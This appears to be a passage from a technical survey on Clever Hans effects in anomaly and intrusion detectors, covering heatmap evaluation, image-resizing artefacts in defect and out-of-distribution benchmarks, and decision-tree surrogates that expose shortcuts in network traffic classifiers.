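In a subtler example, the deep model responded mainly to vertical edges in the striped digits. The stripes extend to the edge of the image, but the heatmap was zero along the outer border.

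### Is the design or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that detectors use the wrong features more because of their structure than because of the data, and that even vast amounts of data wouldn't help. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) make the same claim about unsupervised learning in general, and some of their evidence supports it. Changing only a detector's distance formula affected how much its performance dropped when images were resized by a different method.

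A flawed design explains why a detector responds to the wrong features, but the Clever Hans effect also requires right answers. KDE has the same design for every material, yet it reached 94.7% on wood and did poorly on leather (41.5%) and carpet (34.8%). Something about the wood pictures must have made its response to the wrong features produce right answers.

The heatmap may exaggerate the role of the grain. Suppose the grain contributes 0.5 to the squared distance at each of 7,000 pixels, and a hole contributes 1 at each of 200 pixels. The hole then accounts for only 5% of the total of 3,700, and the cosine similarity between the heatmap and a mask of the hole is 0.32, the same as KDE's on wood. But if the grain added 3,500 to every board's score, with or without a hole, it would not affect the ranking. Boards with holes would always score 200 more than boards without, and AUROC would be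 100% entirely because of the holes.

A heatmap divides up the whole score, while AUROC depends only on the differences between scores. A detector can therefore have a poor heatmap and still rank the images correctly for the right reason. Such a detector would be fragile, since unusual grain in a board could easily add more to the score than the 200 points from a hole, but being fragile is different from using the wrong features.

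For wood, Ruff and colleagues provide evidence that the grain did more than add noise. They changed the kernel so that KDE in effect blurred the images horizontally, which weakened the grain but, they say, left the defects intact. If the grain had only been adding noise, AUROC should have risen, but it fell from 94.7% to 87%. They attribute the original figure to a spurious correlation in the test set between KDE's response to the grain and the presence of defects. If they are right, the design made KDE respond to the grain, and the data were also at fault because this response raised its AUROC on the test set.

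This evidence isn't conclusive, because a blur can also weaken small holes. The heatmaps improved only slightly, with average similarity rising from 0.34 to 0.38.

The design explains even less about the one-class detector in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that highlighted watermarks on horse pictures, because cleaner training data would have removed that cue without any change to the detector. The claim that design is the main cause is therefore most plausible for detectors that never see an anomaly in training. Kauffmann and colleagues' deep model isn't quite one of these, because they tuned its last layer with anomalies. They also didn't vary the amount of training data, so their statement about vast amounts of data rests on the theoretical argument.

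### Problems with the Clever Hans score

The Clever Hans score counts an AUROC of 50% as half of a perfect result, although random guessing achieves the same AUROC. A detector that guesses and has a useless heatmap can therefore score close to 50. KDE's third-highest Clever Hans score on MNIST-C was for digits with spatter, where its AUROC was 44.5%, worse than guessing. KDE can't be a Clever Hans there because it doesn't get the right answers.

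A simple correction replaces AUROC with 2 × AUROC − 100, which is zero for guessing and 100 for perfect detection. The autoencoder's score on bottles then falls only from 69.1 to 64.1, so it remains suspicious. KDE's score on zippers falls from 53.7 to 15.1 because most of it came from poor detection.

The Clever Hans score also depends on the size of the defect. A heatmap with the same value everywhere contains no information about location, and its cosine similarity to a mask that covers a fraction q of the image is √q. This is 50% for a defect that covers a quarter of the image and 10% for one that covers a hundredth. A uniform heatmap would match the autoencoder's 25.9% on bottles if the defect covered 6.7% of the image. Small defects therefore raise the score even if the detector is working properly. A heatmap centred on the defect but spread evenly over ten times its area would have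 a similarity of only 32%.

Other measures of overlap also have problems. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) uses the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area shared by the heatmap and the mask divided by the total area they cover. This requires a cut-off for which pixels count as highlighted, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Pixel-level AUROC needs no cut-off, but *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that it can stay high for an imprecise map because most pixels are normal. That benchmark instead uses AUPRO, which gives each defective region equal weight regardless of size.

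A more basic problem is that the score doesn't distinguish a poor detector from a poor explanation. The contamination in the middle of the bottle could have caused the reconstruction errors at the edge, just as one bright pixel caused all three errors in the earlier three-pixel example. Painting over the contamination would show whether it did. If the anomaly score fell to normal, the contamination caused the alarm, regardless of where the heatmap put the relevance.

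### Averaging the three detectors

Because the three detectors have different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues tried combining them:

s_bag(x) = ⅓ (s_KDE(x) + s_auto(x) + s_deep(x))

They first rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, so that no detector would dominate because its numbers were larger. They describe the average of these scores as a kind of logical "or", in which one detector can flag an anomaly by itself, but this works only if its score is high enough. Scores of 9, 0 and 0 average 3, but 4, 0 and 0 average only 1.3, so the average can hide an anomaly to which one detector gave a moderately high score.

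On MVTec, the ensemble had a lower average AUROC than the deep model, but also a lower Clever Hans score. Its heatmaps overlapped more often with the true defects, though they were still quite far from matching the masks. Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first of the four when both measures count.

That ranking is generous, because the Clever Hans score includes AUROC. If a detector gets worse at finding defects but its heatmaps stay the same, its Clever Hans score improves. Averaging heatmaps also tends to raise their similarity to the mask by itself. If three equally strong heatmaps highlight completely different pixels and each has a similarity of 20% to the mask, their average has a similarity of 35%. The ensemble does rely on a wider range of pixels, which may make it more robust, but the wrong cues still contribute to its anomaly score. Kauffmann and colleagues expect it to generalise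 better but don't test this on new kinds of defects.

### The same mismatch in newer detectors

Newer detectors usually compare small patches of an image instead of whole images. *PatchCore* describes each patch using features from a pre-trained network and stores the patches from normal images. It bases the anomaly score on the patch furthest from its nearest stored neighbour, so finding which part of the image was responsible doesn't require a backward pass.

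Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, used this to test PatchCore and two other detectors. One was built on the image network DINOv2, and the other was in the style of PaDiM, which models normal features at each position. The test images were 120 photographs of small production defects, taken with three optical methods. Deng set the alarm thresholds using normal images and repeated the test with three splits of the data. Of 378 alarms on defective images, 230 (61%) came from a location that overlapped the marked defect.

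An overlap can occur by chance, especially if defects tend to appear in the same place. Deng therefore also compared each detector's locations with the masks from *other* images:

lift = P(alarm and overlap with own mask) − P(alarm and overlap with another image's mask)

In eight of the nine combinations of detector and optical method, alarms overlapped the image's own defect not clearly more often than they overlapped defect masks from other images. With LSM-2, the DINOv2 detector had an AUROC of 0.974. Its alarms overlapped the defect in 68.7% of cases and masks from other images in 68.0%, a lift of only 0.007.

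This result means that the 68.7% is not evidence that the detector responded to the particular defect, but it doesn't show that the detector used the wrong features. If every defect were in the middle of the picture, a perfect detector would also have a lift of zero, because all the masks would fit equally well. Deng acknowledges that the test has little power when defects share both position and appearance.

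PatchCore's results with another optical method, ASM, are more worrying. It raised an alarm on 35.0% of defective images and 6.8% of normal ones, so it was clearly detecting some difference between them. But only 3 of its 43 alarms came from a location that overlapped the defect. Unless the masks leave out part of the damage, something other than the defect triggered most of its correct alarms.

The mismatch isn't universal. On a separate collection of magnetic tiles, two patch-based detectors had lifts of 0.203 and 0.231. When Deng compared only tiles with the same type of defect, the lifts were still 0.185 and 0.210.

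Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, are also better at detecting defects than at locating them. *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B scored 73.86 on detection and 64.37 on location, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.93 and 58.94. This gap is weaker evidence of a Clever Hans effect, because locating a defect may be harder than detecting it, and a model can detect a defect correctly but describe its location wrongly.

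De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, examined what PatchCore's distances consist of. For each product category, they trained a small network to split the differences between patches and their nearest normal patches into 64 recurring features. A multimodal language model then used examples of each feature to judge whether it indicated a defect or a distraction, such as glare. On average, the model labelled 40.6 of the 64 as distractions and 22.4 as signs of an anomaly.

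Those counts don't mean that distractions made up most of the score, since some features are much stronger or more common than others. Removing the distracting features raised average AUROC across 40 categories only slightly, from 0.872 to 0.881. On three other categories, photographed under changed lighting, positions or backgrounds, it rose from 0.607 to 0.650. The distracting features also affected the scores of normal and defective images similarly, so they mostly acted like the constant grain in the wood example, adding to the score without helping to separate the two groups.

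## Image resizing and high-frequency noise in defect inspection

A distraction leaves the ranking of anomaly scores intact as long as it adds about the same amount to every score. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that amount changes in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. They used heatmaps to find a distraction in a defect detector, worked out which change to the images would disrupt the detector, and made that change. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the figures below come from its preprint.

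### From heatmap to prediction

The detector, D2Neighbors, compares a product photograph x with N normal ones, pixel by pixel, and combines the distances with a soft minimum:

s(x) = −(1/γ) log [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ Σᵢ |xᵢ − uⱼᵢ|ᵖ)]

With p = 2, this is kernel density estimation with squared distances. The researchers kept the five MVTec categories on which D2Neighbors reached an F1 score of about 0.9 or more: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They chose categories where the detector seemed to succeed because a Clever Hans effect requires correct predictions.

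The heatmaps highlighted the defects but also much else, including bottle borders, printing on capsules, specks on pills, wood stripes and individual toothbrush bristles. Splitting the scores by frequency with a virtual layer showed that the defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies and that the high frequencies contained mainly irrelevant detail.

Much of that detail came from the way the researchers shrank the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. They used *nearest-neighbour* resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. When an image is shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, this method keeps one pixel from each block of sixteen. If that pixel falls on a speck or the edge of a fine stripe, its colour stands for the whole block, and the small image looks grainy. Resizing with *antialiasing* blends neighbouring pixels first, which largely averages out specks and fine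 stripes.

If D2Neighbors depended on this graininess, a better resizing method should change its scores. The researchers did not change the trained detector, but resized the test images with an antialiasing method that is the default in a popular software library. This imitates a factory updating its image-processing software after installing a detector.

| F1, mean of five categories | Nearest-neighbour | Antialiased | Nearest-neighbour, with blur layer | Antialiased, with blur layer |
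|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, p = 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, p = 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, p = 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With p = 2, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the products and their defects were the same.

### Why better images made detection worse

Antialiasing removed noise that had been raising the anomaly scores. Suppose a good board's score, its squared distance from a typical training image, is 1,000. Noise in the training image contributes 400, noise in the board's own image contributes another 400, and ordinary differences between boards contribute 200. The threshold is 1,100, so a defect that adds 200 raises the score to 1,200 and triggers an alarm.

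Antialiasing then removes the 400 that came from the board's own image. The good board now scores 600 and the defective one 800, so both pass inspection. A defect must now add more than 500 to trigger an alarm, instead of more than 100. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, says that a drop in noise can lead a detector to treat every product as normal.

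The defective board in this example still scores 200 more than the good one, so a new threshold of 700 would separate them again. The published F1 scores suggest that much of the real loss also came from thresholds that no longer fit the scores. In MVTec's standard test sets for these five categories, 403 of the 503 images show a defect. If the researchers used all of them, a detector that flagged every product would have an average F1 of 0.88. D2Neighbors and PatchCore reached only 0.80 and 0.85 on antialiased images, so lowering their thresholds would have raised both scores.

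The same calculation makes the original scores less impressive. Flagging every product gives an F1 of 0.90 on capsules and 0.92 on pills, and D2Neighbors with p = 2 reached 0.91 and 0.92, so its scores on those two categories are hardly evidence that it could recognise defects. Its scores on bottles, toothbrushes and wood are better evidence, since flagging everything there gives only 0.83 to 0.86. Across all five categories, D2Neighbors had an F1 of 0.92 and missed 4% of defects, which implies that it also flagged nearly half of the good products, although this estimate is rough because it combines averages.

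### The power p and the effect of noise

The value of p determines the weight of many small differences relative to a few large ones. Suppose noise changes 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each, and a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 each. With p = 1, the noise adds 1,000 to the distance and the defect adds 100. With p = 2, each adds 100. With p = 4, the noise adds 1 and the defect adds 100.

The average losses followed this order, at 0.19 for p = 1, 0.12 for p = 2 and 0.08 for p = 4. The difference was largest on capsules, which lay on a slightly rough surface that produced noise all over the image. Their F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.45 with p = 1, but only from 0.90 to 0.88 with p = 4.

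A higher power isn't a dependable remedy, though. On antialiased bottles and toothbrushes, p = 4 had the lowest F1 of the three versions.

### PatchCore and the toothbrushes

PatchCore's average F1 fell by 0.07, although one might expect it to ignore pixel noise because it measures distances between learned features of image patches. About three quarters of that loss came from toothbrushes, where F1 dropped from 0.89 to 0.64. No other category lost more than 0.04, and the standard toothbrush test set has only 42 images.

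Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin, bent bristles that mark a defective brush, and that PatchCore's feature network then filtered them out. The bristles must still have been present in the images, because PatchCore reached 0.98 on the same antialiased toothbrushes after the researchers added a blur layer and rebuilt the detector.

PatchCore also started from an unusually low score. The researchers attribute the gap between their F1 scores and those published by PatchCore's creators mainly to the resizing method, so the "original" condition already prepared images poorly for PatchCore.

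### What the blur layer shows

The blur layer replaces each pixel with a weighted average of an 11 × 11 block around it. The researchers put it in front of each detector before training, so it blurred both the training and test images. With the layer in place, D2Neighbors (p = 2) reached 0.93 on antialiased images and PatchCore 0.96.

The similar scores under both resizing methods would be expected from almost any detector, because a strong blur removes most of the difference between a grainy image and a smooth one. The scores on the original images are more informative. Blurring raised them from 0.92 to 0.94 for D2Neighbors and from 0.92 to 0.97 for PatchCore, so the fine detail had not been helping either detector find defects.

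This differs from the watermark in the horse pictures, which the classifier used to recognise horses, so erasing it led to wrong answers. The noise in the MVTec images was present for both good and defective products, so it raised scores over the threshold without doing much to separate the two groups. An alarm still depended partly on something irrelevant, so calling this a Clever Hans effect is reasonable, but "miscalibrated threshold" describes much of the practical problem equally well. AUROC on the antialiased images would show how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

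### How far the result generalises

The experiment is stronger evidence than heatmaps alone because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. But the researchers chose the change after seeing what the detector responded to, so the result shows that this weakness exists but can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary software update would cause such a loss. They also tested only five of the fifteen categories, selected for high F1, and simulated the deployment instead of observing a real one.

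The frequency analysis covers D2Neighbors but not PatchCore, so the claim that PatchCore has the same weakness rests on the resizing and blur results.

No one seems to have independently replicated the resizing test. The closest evidence comes from De Santis and colleagues, who tested three categories under changed conditions. PatchCore's average AUROC across these categories fell from 0.875 under the original conditions to 0.607. On circuit boards it fell from 0.893 to 0.394, which is worse than guessing. Choosing a new threshold can't fix this, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The changes did not involve resizing, so the results show that PatchCore can be fragile, but not that high-frequency noise is the reason.

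Kauffmann and colleagues also examined PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, and found that it rated chest X-rays as similar largely because of text annotations on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP classified 88.6% of test cases correctly, but only 75.2% of those from one of the two image sources, where it flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it.

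### Resized images in out-of-distribution benchmarks

Resizing noise is a more direct shortcut when only the anomalies have it. This happened in benchmarks for *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a detector must recognise images that belong to none of the classes in its training data. Researchers usually treat one dataset as familiar and take the anomalies from another.

The familiar images often come from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. Photographs from other datasets are larger, so researchers have to shrink them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced test sets made this way from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as classrooms and churches, and from a subset of ImageNet. Many later papers used the same files.

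Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that faulty resizing had left visible noise in those files. To check whether the noise gave the images away, they wrote a rule that only measures how smooth an image is. It starts from the *total variation*, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all neighbouring pixels i and j

The anomaly score is then the distance from the average total variation of the training images:

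s(x) = |TV(x) − mean TV of the training images|

This rule does not depend on what an image shows. Tack and colleagues ran it on the old test sets and on new ones they had made with a correct resizing method. They also compared four detectors that learn from unlabelled images, including their own, CSI.

| AUROC (%), CIFAR-10 as familiar | LSUN, old | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, old | ImageNet, fixed |
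|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness rule | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rot | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rot+Trans | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

On the old LSUN images, the smoothness rule did better than three of the four detectors. On the fixed images, it did no better than guessing, while the detectors stayed well above 50%. So the detectors had learned more than the noise, but the old test sets had made them look better than they were.

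A high score for the smoothness rule doesn't always indicate an artefact. The rule also reached 85.9% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, possibly because pictures of digits are smoother than pictures of animals and vehicles.

The fixed test sets also contain different photographs from the old ones, so resizing alone might not explain the drops in the table. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) removes this uncertainty by resizing the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways. It sets each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar, then counts how many LSUN images the detector also accepts.

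A detector based on Gram matrices, which looks for unusual patterns inside a neural network, wrongly accepted 1.8% of the LSUN images after nearest-neighbour resizing, but between 46% and 49% after resizing with three smoother methods. The scenes were the same, so nearly all of its apparent success on this test came from the resizing. Other detectors depended on it much less. When the researchers switched from nearest-neighbour to bilinear resizing, the share of images wrongly accepted rose from 41.5% to 47.8% for a detector that uses only the classifier's confidence, and from 7.1% to 13.0% for their own method.

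### What later benchmarks changed

Tack and colleagues published their fixed test sets, and *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes both the fault and the replacements. Anirudh and Thiagarajan explain that SCOOD, a 2021 benchmark, removed the resizing artefacts and also moved images with familiar content, such as cats from the supposedly unfamiliar dataset, into the familiar group, so that a detector could no longer raise its score by recognising which dataset a cat came from.

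Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, test detectors trained on CIFAR-10 against six other datasets, none of which is LSUN. They also add a test in which altered images of familiar things count as familiar, so flagging a dog because the picture is blurry is a false alarm. All the methods they tried performed much worse on this test than on the standard one. The added test is closer to what a factory needs, since a change of resizing method shouldn't affect which products pass inspection.

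Another approach is to choose anomalies that resemble the familiar images in everything but content. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) collects 31,807 such images from 637 classes and finds that modern detectors respond more strongly to changes in style than to new kinds of object. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, but two detectors scored the picture as much less familiar.

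Resized LSUN images are still used in tests, including those in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which also uses another set of scenes shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Size alone doesn't show whether a file has the artefact, because a good resizing method produces images of the same size.

Correct resizing may not remove every cue of this kind. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) tested whether models could tell which large collection a photograph came from. The researchers shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Three models identified the collection from these differences with 88% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% from the ordinary photographs.

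The researchers conclude that resizing adds a fingerprint specific to each dataset. But the difference image also contains fine detail from the original photograph, including traces of the camera and of file compression. If the datasets already differ in that detail, a detector could still tell them apart even if all of them were resized with the same careful method.

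## Explaining intrusion detectors with small decision trees

A heatmap explains one anomaly score at a time, and people can judge it because they can see the underlying image. Network flows are rows of numbers, and a detector may process millions of them, so researchers often train a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that imitates the detector, to find out what the detector relies on. A common choice is a small decision tree, which sorts flows by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest packet exceeds a certain size. Each path through the tree ends in a class.

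A surrogate's *fidelity* is how often it gives the same output as the detector, whether or not that output is right. A surrogate that copies all of the detector's outputs, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, a tool that extracts small decision trees, and used it to examine published models that had almost perfect scores.

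### How Trustee builds a tree

Trustee needs only a dataset, usually the training data, and a way to obtain the model's outputs. It works in seven steps:

1. Run the model on every example and record its outputs. The trees will learn these outputs instead of the true labels.
2. Draw a random sample from this pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a decision tree on the training part.
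4. Find the test examples on which the tree and the model disagree, and add another copy of each to the pool, with the model's output. Later samples are then more likely to include them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to its k largest branches, meaning the k paths that classify the most examples.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 S times and choose the pruned tree that agrees most with the others.

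Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30%, N = 50, k = 10 and S = 10, which means training 500 trees to obtain one. For a classifier, they measure fidelity as an F1 score that treats the model's outputs as the right answers. If the model's output f(x) is a number, they compare it with the tree's output g(x) using

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the model's average output. A value of 1 means that the tree reproduces every output exactly.

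Step 4 matters mainly for large trees. In one case it made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by two or three points, but it made no difference where a few tests were enough.

Step 7 chooses the most typical tree because each tree learns from a different random sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one model without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of examples. Step 7 avoids these outliers, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because agreement depends only on outputs, and two trees can give the same outputs while testing different features.

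### What the trust report shows

Trustee also produces a *trust report*, which contains the pruned tree, with the share of examples that follows each branch, and the distribution of each important feature's values in each class. The report also shows how the model's accuracy changes after retraining without the most important features.

An expert has to interpret these results. If a handful of features classify nearly everything, the model may be using a shortcut, or, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the task may be simple enough not to need machine learning. If accuracy hardly changes after the top feature is removed, they take this as a strong indication of spurious correlations in the data. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a flood of requests raises the number of packets, the number of bytes and the packet rate together, so a sound detector could also lose any one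 of these features and do just as well.

To decide between these readings, the expert has to find out why a feature differs between the classes. Jacobs and colleagues recommend testing the explanation by running the original model on altered or newly collected data. They did this in all four cases below.

### VPN traffic and the missing headers

The first case is a traffic classifier rather than an intrusion detector. This neural network from 2017 predicts whether a recorded session used a virtual private network (VPN), based on the session's first 784 bytes. A VPN carries traffic inside an encrypted connection. The network's creators reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%.

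The tree Trustee extracted had only three tests, each on a single byte, yet it matched every decision the classifier made on the test data. Jacobs and colleagues then looked up what the three bytes meant.

Each sample begins with 40 bytes of metadata that the recording software wrote. In the non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, which contains the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so everything after the metadata is in a different position.

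| Byte | VPN sample without Ethernet header | Non-VPN sample |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | part of the packet's length | fourth byte of the receiver's address |
| 47 | part of the fragment offset | second byte of the sender's address |
| 49 | protocol number (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) | fourth byte of the sender's address |

The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. This is always true when the byte is a protocol number, which can only be 6 or 17, but rarely true when it is part of a hardware address. Only two of the machines that produced non-VPN traffic happened to have such a low value there, and the other two tests deal with these exceptions. None of the three bytes reveals whether a session used a VPN.

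To check the explanation, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like those in non-VPN samples. According to the tree, the classifier should then have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 stayed at 0.955 and fell only when they altered whole ranges of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 | VPN samples still recognised (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.955 | 90% |
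| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 | 90% |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 | 69% |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 | 45% |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 | about 0% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages for precision, recall and F1. In every row, these averages fit a test set that is 55.5% non-VPN and a classifier that gets every non-VPN sample right, with each class weighted by its size.

On the unaltered data, the classifier seems to have recognised about 90% of the VPN samples, roughly the share that lacked an Ethernet header. It probably recognised VPN traffic by the missing header and little else. The figures in the last row fit a classifier that labelled practically everything non-VPN, although Jacobs and colleagues compare the result to flipping a coin. The other 656 bytes of each sample were unchanged, but they weren't enough for the classifier to recognise VPN traffic.

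Altering bytes 0 to 31 as well as 32 to 63 cut recognition from 69% to 45%, although bytes 0 to 31 contain only the recording software's metadata. A later slide deck by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, *AI/ML for Network Security* (2023), identifies one of the cues as byte 23, which records the link type. Its value is 1 if there is an Ethernet header and 101 if there isn't.

### What perfect fidelity leaves open

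The tree and the classifier agreed on the test data but for different reasons. After the change to three bytes, the tree would have labelled every VPN sample non-VPN, while the classifier still recognised about 90% of them, so their agreement on VPN samples would have dropped from 100% to about 10%.

This can happen because a missing header shifts all the bytes after it, so many bytes separate the two classes. A tree needs only a few of them, but the classifier takes in all 784 bytes and can still use the others if someone alters three. As long as these bytes change together, nobody can tell from the outputs which ones the classifier depends on.

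Fidelity therefore always refers to a particular set of inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this part of its definition, which measures the disagreement between a surrogate g and a model f as

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))², over inputs x drawn from a distribution μ

The same surrogate can have a very different fidelity under a different μ. Trustee takes all its inputs from the dataset it receives, so its trees inherit whatever correlations that dataset contains. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) draws a related distinction between matching a model's outputs, called external fidelity, and reaching them by the same process.

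The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the missing headers. It identified the right artefact but not the bytes the classifier needed, so deleting the three bytes the tree used would have fixed nothing. Newer models have similar problems. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, examined recent encrypted-traffic models inspired by language models and found flaws in how researchers had prepared the datasets and trained the models.

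### Heartbleed and the oversized reply

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. The attacker sends a heartbeat message, which normally checks that a connection is still alive, and claims that the message is much longer than it is. A vulnerable server sends back a reply of the claimed length and fills the rest with data from its memory.

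CIC-IDS2017, the benchmark with the broken flows and wrong labels, has only 11 Heartbleed flows, according to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the dataset's 13 attack types and harmless traffic, and reproduced the excellent scores in earlier papers. They then copied examples of the rarer classes until all 14 classes were equally large, and retrained the forest.

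The full tree had 899 nodes, far too many to read, so it was pruned to three branches. The first test is whether the largest packet from the server exceeds about 12,000 bytes. If it does, the tree labels the flow Heartbleed, and this test alone finds all the Heartbleed flows. The other two branches identify password guessing over FTP and SSH by the port number.

The published fidelity of 0.99 must describe the full tree, which nobody can read, rather than this pruned one. The pruned tree's three branches cover three of the 14 classes, or 21% of the examples, and the other 79% end up in a part of the tree that isn't shown.

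When the researchers removed packet size from the data, the total time between packets from the server separated Heartbleed almost as well. The raw packets showed that the attack script had never closed its connection between heartbeats, so each connection stayed open for an unusually long time.

They then ran 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each reply, and the random forest recognised none of them.

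### Is a large reply a shortcut?

The purpose of the attack is to steal memory, so a large reply isn't an accident of how somebody recorded the data. Some of the same researchers acknowledge this in *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), but they still call it a shortcut to rely on packet size alone, since an ordinary web server also sends large replies when people download files.

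Packet size is a genuine sign of the attack, but it seemed sufficient to detect it because the benchmark's harmless traffic had too few large replies. An attacker could also evade a rule based on packet size by stealing less memory at a time.

The 1,000 new attacks had about the same maximum packet size as the originals, so the tree's first test should still have classified all of them as Heartbleed. The forest missed them all, so it can't have been following that rule. The open connection is the most likely alternative, since it was the main thing the researchers had changed. Random forests tend to spread their decisions over several features that contain the same information, whereas a single tree needs only one of them.

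The slide deck makes this less certain, because it describes the new flows as having "backward bytes" similar to those of harmless traffic. The phrase may mean the total bytes in a connection, which fall when each connection carries only one reply. If it means the largest packet, the tree's rule would have missed the attacks too.

The experiment shows that the forest couldn't detect a slightly different Heartbleed attack, and it suggests that the forest depended on a flaw in the attack script. It doesn't show that packet size is a poor sign of Heartbleed. Jacobs and colleagues don't report testing that, which would mean downloading large files from the server and counting how often the forest reported Heartbleed.

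The 1,000 new attacks also make the result look broader than it is. They all came from one tool and had the same packet sizes, so they amount to one new variant repeated many times. The forest had at most 11 different Heartbleed flows to learn from, because its other Heartbleed examples were copies.

### nPrintML and the time-to-live bits

nPrintML is a system that turns every bit of a packet's headers into a separate feature. The value is 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet doesn't have that bit. With 896 bits for each of the first five packets, a flow has 4,480 features. Software then selects and tunes a model automatically. On CIC-IDS2017 the resulting model reached an F1 of 0.999.

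Trustee's tree, with a fidelity of 0.999, first splits on bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, the same field that revealed attacks in the DARPA data two decades earlier. Computers usually start this counter at 64 or 128, and each router lowers it by one. The attacks in CIC-IDS2017 came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so attack packets had passed a router.

| TTL | Binary | Second bit | Third bit |
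|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
| 127 | 01111111 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 00111111 | 0 | 1 |

A single router changes the third bit from 0 to 1, so this bit alone separates packets that have passed one router from those that have passed none. The second bit separates the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) traffic, sent from Windows with a starting value of 128, from most other attack traffic, which came from a Linux machine with a starting value of 64.

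Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits and retrained the model, then repeatedly removed the next most important features and retrained it. F1 was still 0.990 when only the bits of one optional TCP field were left. Because there were thousands of features and the traffic varied so little, another bit almost always separated the classes.

They also tested the original model on about 12 hours of real traffic recorded on their university campus. They labelled the traffic using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detector.

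| Campus traffic | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

The average recall was 0.315, slightly worse than labelling everything harmless would score. This doesn't show that TTL was the reason, because the network, the attacks and the labelling method had all changed. Suricata's alerts may also contain mistakes.

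In a port scan, an attacker tries many ports to see which ones respond. Most scans in the nPrintML training data consisted of one packet, and the tree showed that the model recognised them by the missing second packet. On the campus network, most scans had a second packet, and the model missed 86% of them.

The published recall of 0.143 and precision of 0.120 for port scans mean that the model labelled about 1,630 flows as port scans, of which only about 195 were. Too few harmless flows were misclassified to account for the rest, so at least 1,170 of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows must also have been labelled as port scans. If those attacks consisted largely of single unanswered packets, the missing-packet rule would explain the error. Jacobs and colleagues write that the model labelled only "a few samples" as port scans, which doesn't fit their table.

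### Kitsune and packet volume

Kitsune is the only true anomaly detector among the four cases because it learns from normal traffic alone. The boxplot rule had already found the Mirai attack in Kitsune's test recording using just packet counts, but that result did not show whether Kitsune also relied on them.

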